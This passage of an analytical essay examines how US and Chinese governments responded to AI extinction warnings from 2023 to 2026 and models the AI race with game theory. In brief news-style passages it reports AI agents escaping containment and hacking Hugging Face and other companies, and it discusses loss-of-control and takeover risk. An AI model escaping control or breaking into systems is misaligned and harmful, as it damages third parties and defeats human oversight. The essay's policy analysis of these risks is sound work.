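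Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, see this as part of a cycle that began in 2017, when China's leaders began paying close attention to AI. The balance between control and growth has shifted with the leaders' view of China's economy and technological position. When they think China is behind, they tend to put growth first. On this account, Americans who tell Beijing it is losing the race weaken Chinese regulation, whether or not they mention extinction.

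#### Loss of control and American motives

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI for several years. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing published in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. A revised national framework for AI safety, issued in September 2025, lists loss of control among the risks. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang presented safety as a condition for moving fast on AI rather than a reason to stop. He compared AI to a car, saying that a driver needs working brakes before he can accelerate with confidence.

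The same officials often also criticize the United States, usually without naming it. The 2023 initiative also objects to exclusive blocs and to the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi combined the two themes in his conference speech of July 2026.

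With these statements, Beijing is trying to persuade other countries to stop treating chips and models as security matters, although it treats AI as one at home. Its motive is that Washington justifies its export controls on security grounds. The officials may also be sincere about the danger. But most of these speeches were for foreign audiences, particularly in developing countries that also resent American restrictions, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders tell one another.

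By contrast, the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), printed an essay in January 2025 called *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. According to the introduction to an English translation, editors check that the paper's contents agree with military and party positions. The essay is therefore good evidence that the army considers AGI a respectable subject for officers, but it is weak evidence that commanders are planning for AGI, because it is a single piece on page 7.

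Chinese experts also disagree about whether building larger language models, as American companies are doing, will lead to AGI. The heads of two Chinese start-ups, Moonshot and Zhipu, have said they aim to reach AGI this way, according to the policy journal American Affairs. Other researchers in China disagree with this view. American opinion is less uniform than the journal claims. A Chinese official who doubts that larger language models lead to AGI has less reason to fear that an American company will soon give Washington a decisive strategic advantage.

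### What American analysts say China thinks

American analysts often start from the same Chinese publications and emphasise the threat. RAND (2026) reviews PLA publications and statements up to mid-2025. It describes the use of AI throughout the armed forces as a top priority for Xi, in support of a plan to match or surpass the American military by mid-century. A post on Lawfare describes Chinese military thinkers who expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for human minds and keeping people in charge of weapons becomes a liability.

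*Red Lines* (2026), a report on the dangers of advanced Chinese AI, asserts that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Xiao found that Chinese officers believed almost the same thing about DeepMind. Each side has some evidence, since Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services and the Pentagon has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But if both governments treat every product from the other country's companies as a military advance, either can feel threatened by a commercial launch.

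*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines 59 articles that Chinese officers and other defence experts published in Chinese journals between 2020 and 2022. CSET looked for what these experts thought was going wrong, and they described a series of obstacles to developing and using military AI. CSET notes that American assessments often leave out these Chinese views of their own progress. The articles are now several years old, and the experts may have exaggerated the problems to win funding. Even so, American officials who read about China's ambitions but not its difficulties could repeat the Air Force's mistake over the missile gap and judge a rival's strength by its aims.

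## How governments responded to AI warnings, 2023–2026

Officials' actions after hearing the warnings are better evidence of how the warnings affected policy than their written statements. Their responses fall into four kinds: ordinary regulation, national securitisation (treating AI as a matter of national security against a rival), international cooperation, and inaction, including statements that change nothing. Many responses mix two of these.

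The cause of a government's response is harder to establish. A warning probably mattered if officials quoted it, acted soon afterwards and did roughly what it recommended, but rivalry, lobbying and real accidents also influenced them.

### Bletchley and Biden's order

The best evidence that a warning led to cooperation comes from Britain. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. He quoted the statement in a speech that October, though he added that extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". Sunak also wanted Britain to become the home of global AI regulation, but that national motive doesn't explain why the summit was about safety, since one on investment would have raised Britain's standing just as well.

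Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, invited China to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park despite objections from his predecessor Liz Truss and others. On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration committed them only to research and further meetings, and China did not join a separate agreement the next day on government testing of new models. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to do such testing.

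The Bletchley summit shows that fear of a shared danger can bring rivals together to talk, although none of them gave anything up to attend. The later summits focused less on that danger. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

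President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit. Its reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception, which is the fear behind the extinction statement.

Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to collect information from AI developers, and it did not direct anyone's research. The act gives a president power over industry, but it also lets the government survey companies about what they can produce. The Commerce Department relied on that survey power in September 2024, when it proposed that developers report every quarter. Some Republicans still called this an abuse of a law meant for emergencies. They had a reasonable point about precedent, since a later president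 could use the act more aggressively. The Commerce Department had not finished its rule when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biden's order was therefore ordinary regulation that relied on an emergency law. The warnings probably influenced its contents, as did the sudden popularity of ChatGPT. Biden's officials took both the dangers of AI and competition with China seriously, and saw no need to choose between them. The administration had restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, before the extinction statement, and in October 2024 Biden told military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster while testing it for safety.

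### The race in official policy, 2024–2025

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most extreme official proposal of the period. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority for scarce supplies.

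The commission's call for a government AGI project was clearly an attempt at national securitisation, and it is the closest any official body has come to what critics of AI warnings describe. The commission accepted that AGI would transform the balance of power, but its recommendation did not mention that anyone might lose control of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted a government project five months earlier, and the commission may have borrowed from him or from the companies' own claims about AGI. But Congress created the commission to study the dangers of trade with China, so it would have looked for a Chinese threat anyway, and its report offered little evidence that China was running a crash programme. Congress, which securitisation theory would call the enabling audience, did not fund the project.

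A year later Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission. In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump (2025) said America was in "a race for global technology dominance". The programme is more modest than the comparison suggests. It has the Department of Energy combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to speed up scientific research, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), and it is not a secret attempt to build AGI.

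Trump's main policy document on AI was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*. It opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan called for fewer regulations, more data centres and tighter control of exports to rivals. It also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for government tests of whether these systems could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The administration wanted to race, but it kept some of the safety programme, mostly the parts about what an enemy could do with AI.

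That December, Trump used the race to argue against regulation by the states. His order (Federal Register 2025, pre-publication copy) states that America is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. It specifically criticized a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. Governments can evidently use fear of a rival to remove ordinary rules as well as to create extraordinary powers. Companies that disliked those rules had already wanted them removed for commercial reasons.

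Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he still gave the centre national security work. It was to test American models for dangers such as biological weapons and check foreign ones for backdoors. In September it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged the company's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

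Both institutes continued to test AI systems, so their work changed less than their new names suggest. However, the administration also gave the American centre the task of monitoring a rival, which was not part of its predecessor's founding purpose. Warnings of extinction are unlikely to explain this addition, because that administration was the one least receptive to them.

### A voluntary test for models that can hack

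By June 2026 the Trump administration had found an AI danger it took seriously. Some new models were so good at finding software flaws that they could help attackers break into important networks. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the order Trump signed on 2 June as an apparent reaction to this danger.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered. Agencies measure a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) explicitly bars reading the order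 as authority for any compulsory licence.

The order is better described as very light regulation run by a spy agency than as an extraordinary measure. A company may refuse to take part in the tests, and although secrecy can be an extraordinary measure, governments have long classified what they know about hacking. The order also leaves out models that anyone can download, as Sanger and Volz pointed out in the *New York Times*. This is a large gap, and Chinese companies release many of these models. An administration mainly worried about China would presumably have wanted to close that gap, and one mainly worried about the technology would have made the tests compulsory.

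### The warnings of 2026 and Trump's reply

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also broken into other companies' systems.

More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter that summer asking the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Sanger and Volz say it was deliberately modelled on Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. That was an odd choice, since Einstein's letter warned about a rival and helped to start a bomb programme. In September, Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused the two leading companies of claiming to be concerned while rushing to build superhuman systems.

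On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing a three-step plan that he later summarised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would together control the pace of development. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing companies, expressed support.

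That same week a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied. He said his concern was that America would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win. Two days earlier, Scott Bessent had warned that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Both men thought AI mattered enormously, but neither thought extinction was the real danger. They could have come to see AI as important because of the warnings, what AI companies tell investors, or the technology's visible improvement. The order of events doesn't show which of these influenced them. Trump's policy already treated AI as a race in July 2025, so the warnings of 2026 cannot have started that policy, and they did not slow the race, at least at first.

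Sanger and Volz's comparison with 2001 shows that the warnings gave the US government little licence to act. After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act against even a 1% chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, put the risk of mass extinction within ten years above 10%. His figure may well be wrong, and nobody can check it, but officials who believed it would probably not have left AI testing voluntary.

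Fear of the president and pressure from companies also explain the inaction. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cyber security agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He had seen technology executives telephone Trump to complain about a possible new policy, which officials then changed or dropped. This is only one former official's account, but it describes officials holding back rather than panicking.

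On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council, though a briefing does not by itself commit the council to act. The council can authorise sanctions and force, which makes it the closest thing humanity has to a body that could grant extraordinary powers on its behalf. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so anyone who wants the council to restrain an AI race has to persuade both countries first.

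### The accord and the new name

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page accord commits each company to controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors to oversee the rest. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

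The accord's signatories promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording fairly describes what had gone wrong in July. The accord also mentions biological and chemical threats, and names no rival country. Real incidents therefore probably shaped it more than warnings of extinction did, although the people giving those warnings had spent weeks publicly explaining what the incidents meant.

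Self-policing suits the companies, but it may not stay entirely voluntary. A second law firm points out that regulators could act against a signatory that broke its public promises, for example if a listed company misled its investors. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that courts and insurers may come to treat the four layers as the normal standard of care. Competition law could also work against restraint, and plaintiffs have already sued under it over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI down.

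On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term means the same as the old one, so it covers a chatbot on a government website as well as a system far more capable than any person. The order called for a proposed legal definition within 60 days and did not change anyone's duties. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered people who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he did not announce a penalty.

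For years, worried researchers had used "superintelligence" for the kind of AI they feared. In the order, the administration treated the word as a compliment to American industry. Officials had accepted the largest claim about what AI could become, but dropped the concern about danger that had led researchers to make it.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose is to make sure that America continues to lead the world. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the government's personnel office. The force had held its first meeting by 16 October (Sundance, 2026, *DNI and Super Intelligence Chairman Jay Clayton Discusses Status of SI Force*).

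The choice of Clayton, an intelligence chief, to lead the task force suggests that the White House sees AI mainly as a security matter. But the members also include a consumer regulator, and Trump told the task force to consult public interest groups and religious organisations, which would be unusual if it were planning a secret crash programme. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due about 1 February 2027, will be better evidence of the White House's view than the membership list.

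The military changed its vocabulary too. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office, which dates from 2021, the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's programmes and contracts continue as before. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, described its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain" (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had taken a more substantial step on 30 September, when he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. In early November the Justice Department created a task force to stop foreigners and fraudsters from stealing or misusing American AI.

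These last measures come closest to national securitisation. But armies were adopting AI long before 2023, and none of the officials cited the danger of losing control of AI to justify them. The office's new name probably reflects Trump's order more than any new view of the threat.

### Talks with China

American officials were promising to win the AI race while also holding talks with China, the other main competitor. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, though Xinhua is a state news agency and uses such words freely. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid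 AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

Bessent, who was leading the American side, said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He was speaking before he travelled to China for the next meeting, and he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November.

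The leaders discussed AI there in November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue with its own agenda.

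The agreement is thin, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The 2026 agreement covers far more weapons, but the only record of it is Bessent's description. Its terms "major military actions" and "involved" are also so vague that an army that wants to act quickly could interpret them in almost any way.

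Trump also said the two leaders would introduce some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He told reporters in the same days that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Bessent saw no contradiction and described the race and the military agreement as separate matters. He said the best protection against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. A scandal over alleged Chinese spying at Nvidia around that time gave the measure an obvious cause unrelated to fears of extinction.

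The two governments therefore advanced both their cooperation and their rivalry in the same week. This suggests that a government need not choose between fear of a rival and fear of the technology. It may still have to choose when a safety measure would reduce its lead, and neither government has yet agreed to such a measure.

Amodei had asked for almost this combination of safety talks and chip restrictions, and he later praised the incident channel. But Washington and Beijing were already preparing the talks by 8 September, four days before his essay appeared. The earlier warnings and the July attacks may have helped prompt the talks. When Trump was asked about extinction that week, he changed the subject and spoke about winning, then about the state dinner.

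### State laws and Congress

State governments have adopted more ordinary AI regulation than the federal government. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. This includes harm from a model that escapes its developer's control. Illinois has since required safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors.

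SB 53 is the best American example of a warning that was handled through normal politics, without anyone having to name an enemy. Scientists who feared loss of control argued for rules, companies bargained over them, and legislators defined the feared harm by a number of casualties and set a reporting deadline. The state laws are limited, and critics who want a ban consider them hopelessly weak, but they bind companies in a way that the White House accord does not.

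Congress has produced mostly hearings and proposals. Sanger and Volz found that until September, many members thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. After Coxon's resignation, Democrats proposed a select committee on AI. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which, much like the accord, would require risk management and independent evaluation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

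A bill that legislators debate, amend and vote on is still normal politics, even if it proposes a ban. Enforcing a ban worldwide, however, might require extraordinary measures.

The warnings grew sharper in November. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #194* that Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at the US AI Safety Institute before it was renamed, now saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, though the new members do not take their seats until January. Such warnings will then reach a different and less deferential group of lawmakers, although voters had many reasons to elect them and the result was not a referendum on AI.

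### Do companies profit from talk of doom?

Many people think the warnings are a form of marketing, because a company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, instead called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting heavy regulation. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, blamed the cyber security industry for the alarm. Both men had financial interests in the matter, since Sacks invests in technology and Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

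Anthropic attracts most of the suspicion. By September it was leading the industry commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but asks why the public should trust the man who is ahead to set the pace. Others think he wants regulation that only rich companies can survive. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarizes the argument of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that rules for the leading laboratories would let them "close the club" behind them. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative site Hot Air, adds that the outside evaluators would come from groups with financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

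The last complaint is fair, because an auditor who depends on the company he audits is not much use. A government could reduce the problem by licensing and paying the evaluators itself. Le Pogam's objection also has some merit, but rules that apply only to the most advanced models would not affect small companies until their models were nearly as advanced as the leaders'.

On 30 November Amodei announced restraints that probably cost Anthropic money, which the company should have avoided if its warnings were only marketing. It had delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment with human intentions. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, barred each such model from helping to develop its successors for 14 days after training, and moved more than 100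 staff from improving its models to safety and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a business where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google had launched four new models since mid-October.

These costs are modest, and most of the evidence for them comes from Anthropic. The company had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, earlier in November, so a pause on releases came at a convenient time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and himself fears superintelligence, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and drawing others along.

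Amodei also asked Congress for powers that would bind his own company. Under his proposals, regulators could block the training or release of an unsafe model, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", and a company risks little by asking for a law that will probably not pass. Still, a company that merely wanted attention could have asked for less. Amodei most likely believes the warning and also expects Anthropic to benefit from having given it.

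Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This reason matters more to the argument about arms races than his motives do, because he is warning of a danger to everyone while also raising the threat of a rival. Critics of AI alarm would do better to quote this sentence than to accuse him of advertising, since it shows how easily fear of AI and fear of a rival combine into one case for staying ahead. The White House had reached the same conclusion well before he wrote, without basing it on the danger of AI.

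### Which responses the warnings caused

The table groups the main responses and gives their most likely causes. Several of these judgments are uncertain, especially where an accident and a warning about it came within weeks of each other.

| Response | Kind | Likeliest causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | International cooperation | The extinction warnings and British ambition |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Ordinary regulation under a defence law | The warnings, and the arrival of ChatGPT |
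| Proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project", 2024 | Attempted national securitisation | Rivalry with China |
| Renamed safety institutes, 2025 | Continued testing, with more stress on security | Changed political priorities, and rivalry in the American case |
| AI Action Plan and the order against state laws, 2025 | National securitisation in language, deregulation in practice | Rivalry and commercial interest |
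| NSA-led model tests, June 2026 | Voluntary regulation, partly secret | New hacking abilities |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Self-regulation, close to inaction | The July incidents and commercial interest |
| Super Intelligence Force and military reorganisation, autumn 2026 | National framing, with few new powers so far | Rivalry, military ambition and public pressure |
| US–China dialogue and military agreement, autumn 2026 | International cooperation, mostly verbal | Shared worry about incidents, and diplomacy |
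| State laws, 2025–26 | Ordinary regulation | The warnings, incidents and local politics |

The government responses most clearly linked to warnings of a threat to humanity are a summit, a reporting requirement and some state laws. The clearest cases of national securitisation come from people whose first concern was China. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if, as critics argue, warnings of extinction pushed governments into racing. The officials who believed the warnings most should then have raced hardest, but Sunak invited China to Bletchley, and Trump is racing even though he says extinction does not worry him.

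Critics reasonably reply that a warning can influence someone who accepts only half of it. An official who hears for three years that AI might overpower humanity could dismiss the talk of catastrophe as nonsense and still remember that the technology is supposed to be immensely powerful. The Trump administration fits this description well. It accepted that the stakes were huge and adopted the word "superintelligence", but rejected the danger usually associated with it. If the warnings worked this way, the people who gave them helped to increase the perceived value of leading in AI.

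The pattern holds only in part. Trump has also said that AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", and his administration tests for concrete dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Sunak and Biden accepted more of the warning than he did. The pattern also doesn't prove that the warnings influenced officials, who had heard from other sources that the stakes were high. Putin said so in 2017, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did in 2019. AI companies say so whenever they raise money, and would have done so even if nobody had warned of extinction.

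Judging by the dates, America's race with China began before the extinction statement. The dates are the best evidence available until historians can read the officials' private papers.

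## Game models of an AI race

American officials have called AI a race for years, but a country can talk about a race without being in one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of the race narrative from those of an actual race. Those dangers include developers cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites it, adds that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

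It is still unclear whether the United States and China are both racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a country is racing when its main aim in developing advanced AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. They did not think a race had begun by that standard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But Axios journalists, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), recalled that President Biden's senior officials privately judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning.

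A country can therefore race against a rival that is doing something else, or race because it wrongly believes the rival is ahead, as in the missile gap. The argument about AI warnings depends on whether such a belief, or a belief that AI endangers everyone, gives governments a reason to race. Game theorists study this by listing each side's choices and giving each side a number, called a payoff, for how much it values each outcome.

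### A worked example

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or halt, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one country's payoffs under three sets of beliefs. The other country's payoffs mirror them, and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

| This country | Rival | No shared danger | Shared danger | Shared danger and fear of losing |
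|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Halts | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Halts | Races | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −1 | −1 |

With no shared danger, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival halts, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if they both kept quiet.

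Now suppose both governments come to believe that superintelligence might escape control, so that racing by either or both would lower both countries' payoffs by 2. Halting is now the best reply to halting, because it gives 3 and racing gives 2. Racing is still the best reply to racing, because a country that halts alone suffers the damage anyway. Each government should halt only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to halt. At exactly 50%, halting and racing both give an average payoff of 0.5.

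The greater the danger, the less confident each side needs to be that its rival will halt. If the extra loss is *c*, and *c* is greater than 1, the required probability is 1/*c*. A loss of 4 requires a probability of one in four, and a loss of 10 requires one in ten.

The warning doesn't prevent a race if only one government believes it. The other still sees the payoffs in the first column, so it races. The believer can predict this and races too, since −1 is better than −2. Much the same happens if both governments believe the warning but neither knows that the other does. A government should race if it thinks its rival is probably a sceptic, because a sceptic is certain to race.

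In these cases the warning is useless but harmless, since it never makes racing more attractive. A warning about losing to the rival does make racing more attractive. In the last column, each government also believes that halting alone would leave it at the rival's mercy. Both could still halt, but each would need to be more than five-sixths sure that the other would too. If such warnings also raised the value of racing alone from 2 to 4, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma, and each government would race even if it were certain the other would halt.

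A warning of danger to humanity can also encourage racing if a government trusts its own scientists to control superintelligence but doesn't trust its rival's. The extra loss of 2 then arises only if the rival wins. Racing alone still gives 4, halting alone still gives −2, and if both race with equal chances of winning, each expects 0. Racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does, and the gain from racing when the rival races doubles from 1 to 2. Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for an American lead has roughly this form, because he expects the lead to allow time for safety work. This version of the game best supports critics who say that alarm about AI leads to racing, because a government can race out of fear for everyone if it thinks the danger depends on who builds the technology.

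When AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it, warnings help if both governments believe them, each knows that the other does, and each can check what the other is doing. Even when both believe the warnings, a joint halt and a race are both stable outcomes, so two governments that would prefer to halt may still race if neither can see that the other has stopped.

### The trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*

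*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing defeats itself. Futerman had criticised Aschenbrenner's essay earlier that year. For the sake of argument, the paper accepts racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival.

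On these assumptions, a country that races faces three dangers. A rival that expects to lose might attack before the project is finished. If the project survives, its makers might lose control of a system that can defeat the world's strongest armies. Katzke and Futerman think this loss of control is more likely if AI can give one state a decisive advantage. Rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, so one state would gain such an advantage only if progress was extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop controls. Finally, if the makers keep control, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies, so winning the race could end democracy in the United States.

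Katzke and Futerman argue that these dangers put rational governments in a trust dilemma, the same kind of game as in the table's second column. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a payoff of 10 for each country and mutual racing a payoff of 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0.

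With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This fits their conclusion that even far from perfect inspections could make an agreement work. But they chose the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint themselves. If it were 3, each government would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back, and weak inspections might not persuade it of that.

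They also give an example in which a rational government races despite the danger. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. A warning that raised the risk of losing control to 30% would persuade it to hold back, and a further warning that raised the chance of China building superintelligence to 40% would persuade it to race again. The example leaves out the possibility that China would see American restraint and become less likely to start its own project.

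Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises would be enough. A government that breaks a public promise loses some credibility, but that loss matters little to a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Inspections don't change the payoffs, but they remove the hope of cheating unnoticed. However, an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see enough to threaten its security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare.

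Inspection is easiest when the forbidden technology looks different from civilian technology and is not already in use throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nothing would depend on it yet.

This is the weakest part of their case, because AI companies also use very large data centres to train the models they sell, and an inspector might struggle to tell the next commercial model from a step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

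### RAND's two models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, shows how the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma can come from the same model. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. One of them is certain to build it. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

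A country that accelerates alone therefore gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

which is its extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2. The gain is then 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate. If the cost is 4, each should keep to the baseline pace when it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do so.

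Different warnings would change different terms in the formula. Persuading both governments that careless development could be catastrophic raises *c*, while persuading them that the winner will dominate the loser raises *A* − *B*. A warning that AI will be enormously powerful may raise both, and if it doubles both, the governments need the same amount of trust as before. But an official may believe that AI will be powerful and dismiss the danger, as Donald Trump appears to. For that official, only *A* − *B* rises, so the warning makes racing more attractive.

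#### When the game repeats

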